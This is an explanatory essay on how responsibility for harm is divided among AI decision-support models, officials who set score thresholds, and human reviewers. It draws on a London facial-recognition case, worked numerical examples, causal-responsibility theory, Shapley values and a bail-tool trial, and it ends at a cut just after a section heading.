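# Attributing harm to AI decision support when humans set the thresholds

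## How does a score become a decision, and what does the threshold choose?

AI decision support is software that assesses a person or a case and leaves the decision to a human. Police forces use it to identify faces in crowds and forecast crime, child-welfare agencies use it to screen calls about families, hospitals use it to flag patients who may be getting worse, and armies use it to propose targets. The software typically produces a score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the case is one the institution is looking for. Officials choose a threshold, the score at or above which the institution acts or sends an alert. An operator, the person who sees the score or the alert, then makes or approves the decision. When the result harms someone, the developer can blame the threshold, the officials can blame the operator, and the operator can blame the software. Working out how much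 each contributed to the harm starts with identifying what each controls.

### From a face to a stop

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that supports young people, walked past a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge. The force was using live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The system matched him to his brother, who was on the list for breach of bail after an allegation that he had caused Mr Thompson grievous bodily harm. Officers stopped Mr Thompson, questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's press summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a case he later brought and lost against the force's revised policy.

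The full judgment of the High Court (2026) describes how the system works, based on the revised policy. The software turns each watchlist photograph and each passing face into a set of numbers, compares the sets, and produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds a pre-set threshold, officers get an alert. They compare the images and decide whether the match is viable and what to do about it. On the day of the stop, the threshold was 0.6. The force raised it to 0.62 and then to 0.64 that July.

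| Link in the chain | In Mr Thompson's case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to predict | Whether a passer-by is someone on the watchlist | The force, which decides whom to look for |
| Data | A stored image of the brother and a live image of Mr Thompson | The force for the watchlist, the developer for the training data |
| Score | The similarity of the two faces | The developer |
| Threshold | 0.6 | Senior officers |
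| Operator | The officers who acted on the alert | The officers, with the training and time the force gives them |
| Action | A stop, questions, a threat of arrest | The officers, under the force's rules |
| Harm | Distress, anger, fear of another false match | Nobody fully, since the same stop costs different people different amounts |

For the fourth row, national guidance in the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) describes the threshold as configurable and leaves it to the senior responsible officer to decide what level of false alerts is acceptable.

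According to the court, the software detected a high degree of similarity between two brothers, which is roughly what a similarity score is for. A better algorithm might have told them apart. A higher threshold might have prevented the alert, depending on Mr Thompson's own score, and a more careful officer might have resolved the matter quickly. Each of these complaints is reasonable, but they concern different parties.

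### Errors and their denominators

Mr Thompson's case was a false positive, meaning one that was flagged or acted on but should not have been. A false negative is a case that the institution should have flagged but missed. Both errors are easy to count in principle, but their rates can mislead because they depend on the denominator. According to the High Court, between 1 January and 10 September 2024 the Metropolitan Police had one false alert for every 33,435 faces, or about 0.003%. Over the same period, 2.1% of its alerts were false, a rate about 700 times higher for the same mistakes. The force later advertised a false alert rate of 0.0003%, reported in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, which it calculated by dividing ten false alerts by more than three million faces.

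The share of scanned faces that are wrongly flagged matters to someone deciding whether to walk down the street, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know the tool's precision, the share of flagged cases that it flagged correctly. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that really are what the institution is looking for.

In an invented example, an agency screens 20,000 people, of whom 1,000 are true cases, a base rate of 5%. At a low threshold, its model flags 80% of the true cases and 8% of the other 19,000 people. At a high threshold, it flags 60% of the true cases and 2% of the others.

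| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 800 | 600 |
| False positives | 1,520 | 380 |
| False negatives | 200 | 400 |
| Everyone flagged | 2,320 | 980 |
| Precision | 34% | 61% |

The low threshold flags 80% of true cases and 8% of everyone else. Because 19 out of every 20 people screened are not true cases, about two-thirds of the people flagged are flagged by mistake. If only 100 of the 20,000 were true cases, the same model at the same threshold would flag 80 of them along with 1,592 other people, and precision would fall below 5%. Whoever decides whom to screen therefore affects what share of the flags are wrong, even if the model stays the same.

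Nobody retrained anything between the two columns. Officials who raise the threshold spare 1,140 people a wrongful flag and miss 200 more true cases, so what they have done is exchange one harm for another. (How many of the 1,520 false positives to charge to the model and how many to the threshold is a harder problem, since it took both to produce them.)

### The price inside a threshold

Whether the exchange is a good one depends on how bad each error is, and if the score is calibrated, a line of algebra gives the answer. A calibrated score can be read as a probability, so 30% of all the cases with a score of 0.3 turn out to be true cases. Many scores in use are not calibrated. Police in Florida wrongly arrested Robert Dillon after face-matching software returned a 93 percent similarity score, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida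 man*. That score does not mean there was a 93% chance that he was the man in the picture, because the chance also depends on how many other faces the search covered and how many of those would have scored as high.

Calibrated scores can still be useless or harmful. If an agency gave each of the 20,000 people a score of 5%, its model would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a more harmful case, in which a bank scores loan applicants by neighbourhood alone. Black and white applicants with the same score default equally often, so the scores are calibrated, but the bank uses them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

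Now take a calibrated score p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the case alone is a mistake with probability p, and its expected cost is p × C_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the principle: choose the option with the lowest expected cost. So the institution should act when p × C_FN is at least (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

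**p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).**

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a wrongful action, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors, but counts a miss as half as bad as a false positive, which gives a threshold of two-thirds. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a fuller version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. In their bail example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain defendants with at least a 50% chance of offending. The rule assumes that an error is equally bad whoever suffers it and that the decision maker is neutral about risk, but Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that neither assumption has to hold.

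The rule can also be applied in reverse, which is more useful for attribution. Any threshold on a calibrated score implies a weight for a missed case relative to a wrongful action, whether or not anyone had that weight in mind. A threshold of 10% treats one missed case as being as bad as nine wrongful actions. The common threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad, which would be a strange view to hold about a cancer screen. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes the use of 0.5 as a convention with no clear principle behind it.

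Doctors have this kind of disagreement over tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reports no consensus on how high a woman's risk should be before a doctor recommends it, with a plausible range from 1.66% to 3%. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 1.66% treats one missed case as equal to about 59 unnecessary treatments, and a threshold of 3% treats it as equal to about 32. A more accurate risk model would not settle this disagreement, because doctors can agree on every patient's risk and still disagree about whom to treat.

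In the invented example, going from the high threshold to the low one finds 200 more true cases at the price of 1,140 more wrongful flags, or 5.7 for each case found. Officials who choose the low threshold are acting as if a missed case were at least 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful flag. (Net benefit, a measure that hospital researchers use to judge alerts, builds an exchange rate like this into a single number.)

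### Rudner's argument

The idea that a standard of evidence involves a value judgement predates machine learning. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that since no hypothesis is ever completely verified, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, retells Rudner's example of a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate bearings that tests show are equally likely to be good. One might well ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine.

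Jeffrey accepted the example but concluded that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to the people who have to act. A physician inoculating a child and a vet inoculating a monkey need different levels of assurance about the same vaccine, so no single verdict can serve both. Decision support divides the work in nearly the same way, with a developer supplying the score and an institution supplying the threshold.

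Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's view and objected that announcing a probability of p already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he ranked the objection among the weightiest against his view. The objection has some force for software. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that building a classifier already involves managing the risk of error in its intended use. As Silk (2021) explains the point in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, a developer can train a model to avoid some errors more than others or to treat all errors alike, and either way the developer has weighed the errors before any official sets a threshold. An error attributed to the model can therefore partly reflect a policy choice made during development.

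Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject Rudner's argument as a claim about science. They argue that the possibility of misleading evidence does not show that social values should set scientific standards, and that judging evidence in research is separate from deciding what to do. Even if they are right about science, Rudner's conclusion still holds for practical thresholds such as a police alert setting, which a force chooses to decide whom to stop.

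### The people just above the line

At the low threshold, 66% of the people flagged are false positives. The rate is 39% among the 980 who would also clear the high threshold, and 85% (1,140 people) among the 1,340 flagged only at the low threshold.

This pattern holds wherever higher scores mean higher risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss it under the name infra-marginality. Precision averages the risk of everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, but the choice of threshold only affects people near it. With a calibrated score and a 10% threshold, about nine in ten people just above it are false positives, even if overall precision is high. If an official lowers a threshold and defends the decision by citing overall precision, that figure mostly reflects people the old threshold would have flagged anyway. For the same reason, a gap in error rates between two groups is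 poor evidence that they faced different thresholds. If one group has a higher base rate, its false positive rate will usually be higher under the same threshold.

### Capacity and the other settings

Some institutions set a threshold through their capacity, without ever picking a number. A unit with room for 100 investigations takes the 100 highest-scoring cases, so the score of the hundredth case becomes the threshold. In the invented example, an agency with 980 places has chosen the high threshold and an agency with 2,320 places has chosen the low one, even if the people deciding discussed only the budget.

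Thresholds set to match capacity also change without anyone deciding to change them. If the agency screens 40,000 people the next year, with the same mix of scores and the same 980 places, the cut-off rises above the high threshold, and the agency passes over people it would have investigated a year earlier. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) contrasts these thresholds with ones based on predictive performance, such as a minimum share of true cases caught, which stay fixed when operating conditions change. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), which deals with hard resource limits, keeps the model fixed and compares candidate thresholds as a separate, explicitly ethical step, which at least makes the choice visible. The cost rule does not imply that investigating stops being worthwhile at the hundredth case.

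The threshold is one of several policy choices, meaning settings that the institution decides. Another is which outcome to predict. A police force that wants to forecast crime usually has records of arrests, and if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests well will overstate that group's offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and see no easy fix.

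The false positive rate also depends on the length of the watchlist. The High Court cites tests of the Metropolitan Police's system at a threshold of 0.6, where the rate was 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list and 1 in 6,000 with 10,000. The force's real lists averaged 15,537 people over eight months from September 2024.

The outcome also depends on what follows the alert, including how many operators are on duty, how long each has to look, what else is on the screen, and what a flag leads to. Of the force's 12 false alerts between January and early October 2025, four led to no contact with the person. Mr Thompson's led to a demand for fingerprints and a threat of arrest. A threshold of 0.64 could at most have prevented the alert. Whether the officers or the force are responsible for the threat depends on what the force's rules required officers to do when an innocent person refuses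 a demand.

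## Can harm be divided when the model, the operator and the policy were all needed to produce it?

Suppose the invented agency from the last section runs its model at the low threshold. The model gives a high score to a woman who is not a true case, a reviewer approves the flag, and the agency investigates her. She wants to know whose fault it was.

The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) call it one of the fundamental definitions of causation in law in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. A lower score, a higher threshold or a refusal by the reviewer would each have spared the woman, so her case has three causes. The test can also clear whoever chose the threshold. If her score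 was so high that the high threshold would have flagged her too, the choice between the two thresholds made no difference to her.

Under the but-for test, the model, the operator and the policy are each a cause of the whole harm, because removing any one of them would have prevented all of it. The test therefore gives no way to divide the harm among them.

### Two careless reviewers

Now suppose the agency sends every flag to two reviewers and investigates if either approves. Both approve. If one of them had refused, the other's approval would still have been enough, so neither approval passes the but-for test. A careless colleague has turned a cause into a non-cause. (If the agency required both approvals, each would pass again, since either reviewer could have blocked the investigation.)

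*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) describes the same gap in an election that Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, yet the votes surely caused the victory. Halpern and Judea Pearl close the gap with a definition based on whether the outcome depends on the act under some contingency, meaning after a change to some of the other facts. Any one voter's ballot is a cause because it would have decided the election if five of the other voters had switched sides. Similarly, each of the two reviewers' approvals would have been decisive if the other reviewer had refused, so both count as causes. Wright's NESS test has a similar aim, and defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the Halpern and Pearl definition.

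Who counts as a cause depends on how much detail the causal model contains. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Both are causes of the broken bottle if the model records only who threw, but Suzy is the only cause if it also records whose rock hit. Similarly, if the first reviewer's approval had already sent investigators out when the second reviewer approved, only the first approval caused the investigation, but an agency that doesn't record when each approval was made would have no way to know this.

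### How close each act came to deciding the outcome

Chockler and Halpern turn this into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other facts one has to change before the outcome depends on the act. The act's degree of responsibility is then

**1 / (k + 1),**

and it is zero if the act is not a cause at all. A voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, because five other votes must change first. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Each of the two careless reviewers has a degree of 1/2.

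These degrees measure how close each act came to being decisive, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The six winning voters' degrees add up to 6. In the woman's original case, with one reviewer, the model, the threshold and the approval each have a degree of 1, for a total of 3. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the measure matches at a qualitative level how people allocate responsibility.

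If any one of ten reviewers can approve a case and all ten do, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/10, so an agency could lower everyone's degree by adding reviewers who approve everything. Triantafyllou and colleagues found a version of this problem involving just one person. In their example, an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity. His degree of responsibility is 1 if he had no backup plan, but 1/2 if he would otherwise have done it at the second opportunity. They propose a family of measures under which an agent's own backup plans no longer lower its degree, though other people's carelessness still can.

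Triantafyllou and colleagues' other objection to the Halpern–Pearl definition matters more for decision support. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or in the wine, and he picks the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin was reacting to the bodyguard and would have poisoned the water instead. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore accept an act as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when deciding in the imagined case. In simulations of a card game, they corrected for this and a related flaw, and the maximum total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. Reviewers also react to the settings around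 them, so an analyst who imagines a different threshold but assumes every approval would stay the same may be making the same mistake.

### What the reviewer knew

Degrees of responsibility don't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations it considered possible. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullet. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

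With a single reviewer, approving a flag causes a wrongful investigation only if the flag is mistaken, meaning the person is not a true case. The reviewer's degree of blame for a wrongful investigation is therefore the probability, as he judged it before approving, that the flag was mistaken. At the low threshold, 66% of flags are mistaken, so a reviewer who knows this and approves without looking further has a degree of blame of 0.66. If managers told him that 95% of flags are right, and he believed them, his degree of blame is 0.05.

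Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies after he prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His blame for her death is zero if we judge him by what he knew, but high if we judge him by what he would have known had he read the literature and checked her blood pressure. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so someone has to choose between them by deciding whether he should have known better.

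### Looking up the answer in the log

None of this gives the probability that a different threshold or reviewer would have spared the woman. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls this the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

The agency can often check the woman's score to see whether the choice of threshold was necessary for the harm. If her score lies between the low and high thresholds, she would not have been flagged under the high one, and the probability of necessity is 1. If her score is above both, she would have been flagged either way, and the probability is 0 as long as the reviewer would still have approved. Of the 1,520 people flagged by mistake, 1,140 (75%) score between the two thresholds. The same check on Shaun Thompson's similarity score would show whether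 the police's later, higher threshold would have prevented his alert.

This works only if nobody would have acted without an alert and if operators behave the same way at both thresholds. The second condition may well fail. The high threshold produces 980 flags instead of 2,320, so the same reviewers have more than twice as long for each one and might catch more errors. But they might also notice that most flags are now correct and start approving them without careful checking. In that case the higher threshold would harm some people whom the lower one would have spared.

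No log contains the decision of a reviewer who was not there, so for review the agency has to work from rates. Suppose its reviewers are hasty and refuse 20% of mistaken flags, while careful reviewers would refuse 70%, and neither group ever refuses a true case. A mistaken flag then leads to action 80% of the time under hasty review and 30% of the time under careful review. Let p₁ be the probability of harm with the cause and p₀ the probability without it. If the two kinds of reviewer would get comparable cases, Tian and Pearl's result is that

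**(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁,**

with the upper limit capped at 1. For someone wrongly investigated after a hasty review, the probability that a careful one would have spared them is therefore between 62.5% and 87.5%. The lower figure is exact if careful reviewers never approve a mistaken flag that hasty ones would have refused.

The same formula gives a range from 50% to 100% for a model that makes half as many mistaken flags. The range is so wide because the better model might wrongly flag entirely different people. If the better model exists, the agency can narrow the range by running it on the woman's stored data.

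Average rates can be badly misleading about the people who were actually harmed. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who were not. The obvious calculation attributes 12.5% of deaths among those who took the drug to the drug itself. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 takers died and 28 of every 1,000 non-takers, with equal numbers in each group. Their overall death rate was 1.5%, and based on the experiment it would have been 1.4% without the drug. The difference of 0.1% equals the share of all these patients who took the drug and died, so the drug caused every one of those deaths. Tian and Pearl admit that the numbers are contrived. But a trial comparing careful and hasty review on randomly chosen flags could mislead an agency in the same way if its hasty reviewers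 normally get an unusual mix of cases.

Later work extends these bounds beyond yes-or-no causes and outcomes. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) covers outcomes that come in ordered grades, such as harm from a police alert, which might range from questioning to a search to an arrest. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) covers causes that can take more than two values, as thresholds usually can.

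### Dividing 1,216 wrongful actions

The agency's hasty reviewers let through 80% of the 1,520 mistaken flags, so the agency took 1,216 wrongful actions. It could have used the better model, which makes half as many mistaken flags and catches as many true cases; the high threshold, which cuts mistaken flags by three-quarters; or careful reviewers. We assume for now that each change has the same proportional effect whatever else changes.

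| What the agency changes | Wrongful actions left | Wrongful actions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,216 | 0 |
| Model | 608 | 608 |
| Threshold | 304 | 912 |
| Review | 456 | 760 |
| Model and threshold | 152 | 1,064 |
| Model and review | 228 | 988 |
| Threshold and review | 114 | 1,102 |
| All three | 57 | 1,159 |

Changing only the model would have prevented 50% of the harm, changing only the threshold 75%, and changing only the review 62.5%. These figures add up to 187.5% because many of the people harmed would have been spared by more than one of the changes, and the sum counts them each time.

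Epidemiologists have long faced this problem when attributing disease to one exposure at a time. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that the fractions usually add up to more than 100%, because a heart attack attributable to high blood pressure can often also be attributed to high cholesterol. Similarly, if the threshold caused 75% of the wrongful actions, it would not follow that the model and the reviewers caused only the remaining 25%.

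One way to divide the harm is to change the parts one at a time and credit each with the harm its change prevents. These shares add up to the right total, but they depend on the order, and each party benefits from having its part changed last. If the agency changes the threshold first, that prevents 912 wrongful actions. If it changes the threshold last, after the better model and careful reviewers have already cut the number to 228, that prevents only 171.

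The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over every possible order. Three parts can be changed in six orders. The threshold comes first in two of them and last in two. In the other two it comes second, once after the model (adding 456) and once after review (adding 342). Its share is

**(2 × 912 + 456 + 342 + 2 × 171) / 6 = 494.**

| Part | Changed first | Changed second | Changed last | Shapley share |
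|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 608 | 152 after the threshold, 228 after review | 57 | 285 |
| Threshold | 912 | 456 after the model, 342 after review | 171 | 494 |
| Review | 760 | 380 after the model, 190 after the threshold | 95 | 380 |

The shares add up to 1,159, the number that all three changes together would prevent. In epidemiology, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) uses the same average to divide the risk of stroke among factors such as smoking, diet and blood pressure. Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the paper uses a random sample of orders and suggests at least 1,000.

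If each change only spares people and never harms someone new, a more intuitive method gives the same numbers. It splits each person's harm equally among the parts whose change would have spared them. In the example, 171 people would have been spared only by the higher threshold. Another 171 would have been spared by either the threshold or the model, 285 by either the threshold or review, and 285 by any of the three. The threshold's share is all of the first group, half of each of the next two and a third of the last, which comes to 494.

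### Why divide it this way?

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives a principled argument for the Shapley value. It starts with 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he thinks his own choice makes no difference. They all overfish, and the fish die out. Measured one at a time, each fisherman has almost no blame, which can't be right for the group.

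Friedenberg and Halpern first measure the group's blame by how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the group had coordinated. They reduce the blame if coordination would have been difficult, so fishermen with no common language are less to blame than fishermen who could easily have agreed on a fine. They then divide the group's blame among its members under three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, and renaming the members must not change their shares. Finally, if a member adds at least as much blame to every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, that member's share must be at least as large in the first situation. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all three conditions.

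Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the philosopher David Cooper would reject the first condition. Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has its own percentage of the taste. Levine cites a similar argument by Kempthorne that partitioning causation is meaningless when several factors jointly determine an outcome.

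They are right about only some of the harm. In the example, 323 of the 1,216 people would have been spared by exactly one of the changes: 57 by the change to the model, 171 by the change to the threshold and 95 by the change to review. Assigning those cases requires no theory of fair division. Another 836 would have been spared by more than one change, and here Cooper seems right that there is no further fact about how the harm is divided. Splitting it equally is sensible, but it is a convention. The last 57 would have been harmed even after all three changes, and the method assigns them to nobody.

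### The baseline does much of the work

All of these numbers compare what happened with a baseline, an alternative that someone had to choose. Levine points out that the number of deaths avoided by eliminating obesity would depend on how it was eliminated, since better diets and liposuction would have very different effects on health. Similarly, "better review" has no defined effect until someone specifies how much better the review would be.

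The shares change a lot when the baselines change, even though the agency took the same 1,216 wrongful actions against the same people in every row below.

| Assumption | Model | Threshold | Review | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baselines | 285 | 494 | 380 | 1,159 |
| Careful reviewers refuse 90% of mistaken flags | 247 | 418 | 532 | 1,197 |
| No better model was available | 0 | 627 | 475 | 1,102 |
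| The high threshold by itself makes hasty reviewers careful | 269 | 573 | 317 | 1,159 |
| The alternative to the low threshold is to flag nobody | 241 | 659 | 317 | 1,216 |

(Because of rounding, the last row adds up to one more than its total.) If the standard for careful review rises from 70% to 90%, review overtakes the threshold as the largest contributor, even though reviewers did nothing differently. If no better model was on the market, the developer's share drops to zero. In one row, the threshold changes how reviewers behave. Ferguson and colleagues stress a similar problem in medicine, where a better diet also lowers blood pressure. Analysts who ignore such links can get the separate contributions wrong.

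The last row is an extreme case of a baseline used by Mu and Najib (2026) in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They calculate each party's contribution by assuming that the others would have done everything possible to prevent the outcome. In their example, two cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 12%, because each might have failed to stop. Mu and Najib set that 12% aside as unavoidable and divide the remaining 88 percentage points between the cars, giving 64 to the one with the better chance of stopping and 24 to the other.

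A usable baseline has to be something the institution could reasonably have done. Using whatever would most surely have prevented the harm as the baseline seems reasonable for cars, because braking causes only a short delay. With thresholds, the surest way to prevent wrongful actions is to flag nobody, and the agency would then miss all 1,000 true cases.

The shares also depend on how many parties the analyst counts. If the agency controls both the threshold and the review, it could count as a single party. There are then only two orders, and the model's share is the average of 608 and 57, or 332.5, compared with 285 when the threshold and review are counted separately. Separate counting would therefore favor the developer in a dispute.

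### A causal share is not a share of blame

Raising the threshold prevents more wrongful actions than using the better model or careful reviewers, but it also misses 200 more true cases. The other two changes do not increase the number of missed cases. The Shapley shares above count only wrongful actions, so they do not reflect this difference.

Whether a low threshold is defensible can depend on the model and the quality of review. With the original model and hasty review, the low threshold causes 912 extra wrongful actions to find 200 extra true cases, or 4.6 for each. The better model alone reduces this to 456, or 2.3 for each, and careful review alone reduces it to 342, or 1.7 for each. With both, it is 171, or 0.9 for each. Officials who think that a missed case is three times as bad as a wrongful action could therefore defend the low threshold if they also adopted careful review or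 the better model, but not if they changed neither. Their mistake might then be the combination of settings, even if each setting looks acceptable in a different combination.

Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of blame allows for the cost of acting differently. They describe a committee on which two members hold the same beliefs and both vote against a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Changing her vote would have cost one member 2,000 and the other 500, in units that could cover anything from effort to angry constituents. The first member's degree of blame is 0.073 and the second's is 0.120. The measure takes the weight given to such costs as an input, so someone still has to choose it.

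The calculation assigns 380 wrongful actions to the review stage whether or not the reviewers were at fault. If the agency gave each reviewer thirty seconds per flag, hasty review was a policy choice, and most of the 380 should probably be attributed to the officials who set the workload. If reviewers had ten minutes per flag and spent them on their phones, more of the responsibility would be theirs.

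Better records would help with this, up to a point. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes breaking a harmful event down into the causal contributions of components and mapping these to the parties behind the components, on several dimensions of responsibility. It also calls for recording the weight of each dimension, which would at least let people see where the value judgements came in. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues, however, that no trace of contributions can determine who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm. That seems right, because a log can show that a higher threshold would have spared someone, but not whether officials should have chosen it.

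### A framework built for humans and AI

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) try to build the standard of conduct into their method for attributing responsibility. They object that Shapley values and methods based on actual causation tend to blame whoever contributes more to a task, and that these methods measure blame by real-world probabilities rather than by what a responsible AI system ought to know and do.

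The first objection has some force against the calculation above. Each stage is assigned responsibility for the harm it could have prevented, so review's share rose when reviewers were held to a higher standard. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the reviewers had the means to meet that standard.

Their alternative represents the decision process as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on earlier variables and chance. When the AI model's confidence in a case is high, its output becomes the decision. Otherwise, the case is flagged for a human, who sees both it and the model's output. The blame for introducing this arrangement is the increase in the probability of a wrong decision compared with humans working alone, or zero if there is no increase. A discount then reduces the blame to account for any cost the arrangement saves.

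Qi, Schölkopf and Jin call an error avoidable if humans working alone would not have made it, and inevitable if they would have. They assign responsibility for avoidable errors to the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism. For inevitable errors, the human is responsible if the AI flagged the case, and the AI and the designer are responsible if it did not. They admit that this last rule may seem odd, since a flag would not have changed the outcome, but they argue that the AI should always have considered asking for help.

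Qi, Schölkopf and Jin tested the framework on a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. A simple neural network stood in for the AI, and a stronger one, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, fell from 0.896 for the "doctor" alone to 0.831 for the pair, and the researchers use this drop to measure blame. The pair made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. Under the framework, the "doctor" is responsible for the 2 flagged errors. The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism are responsible for the other 156, although more than half of those would have happened even with a flag.

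The framework doesn't divide those 156 errors between the AI and the designer, although that is the division an agency would most want. The simple network decided alone whenever its estimated probability of pneumonia fell outside a range that people had set. With a wider range, the same network would have deferred more often and some of the 73 avoidable errors would probably not have occurred, but the framework has no rule for how many of them to attribute to the choice of range.

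ResNet-18 is also a poor stand-in for a doctor whom the AI might influence. If a doctor would have made the right diagnosis alone but deferred to the AI's wrong one, the rules would count the error as avoidable and assign responsibility for it to the AI and the designer, and none to the doctor.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's other test used essays by eighth-grade students that two people had graded. They replaced one grader with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and compared the combined grades with the reference grades. Agreement was 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They subtracted this from 1 to get a degree of blame of 0.522. But their definition requires a comparison with human-only grading, which they did not run. Subtracting from 1 amounts to assuming that two human graders would have perfectly matched the reference grades, which themselves came from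 human graders.

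## How can anyone tell what would have happened without the tool?

The essay-grading test at the end of the last section had no human-only comparison, and most institutions that use a score have none either. They know what happened with the tool, and often for only some of the people.

In a US bail decision, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go home on a promise to return or must first put up money. If the person goes home and commits a crime, the mistake appears in the court's records. But if the person stays in jail for lack of money, nobody learns how they would have behaved at home. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where only the outcome of the decision actually made can be observed. The records therefore include false negatives (people who were released and committed crimes) but not false positives (people who were jailed and would not have), so a court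 that jailed everyone would have no visible errors.

### A tool in two layers

In 2017 Dane County, Wisconsin, and Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab began a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for bail hearings. The judge, whom the county calls a commissioner, chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. This choice does not fully determine who is released, because some people pay the bail and others are kept in jail at another authority's request.

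The PSA uses nine factors, covering age, the current charge and criminal history. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A separate formula, the Decision-Making Framework, turns these into a recommendation. According to Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the framework reflects the community's values, state law, local resources and how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate.

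The tool's arithmetic is public, and *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) sets it out. For example, two men aged 20 and 21 have no criminal record, and each is arrested for a violent offence while another charge is pending. The 20-year-old gets three points for a violent offence at his age and one for the pending charge. Four points trigger the violence flag, so the framework recommends cash bail. The 21-year-old gets two points for the offence and one for the pending charge, so he has no flag. He scores 2 for missing court and 4 for new crime. Because both scores are below 5, the framework recommends a signature bond, unless his charge is one of several serious ones that always lead to cash bail.

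The PSA's designers chose the points and what triggers the flag. The framework sets the cutoff at 5 and the rule that a flag means cash bail. Another county could keep every score and move the cutoff to 6. The model and the policy are therefore separate here, and a bad recommendation could come from either.

### Even and odd case numbers

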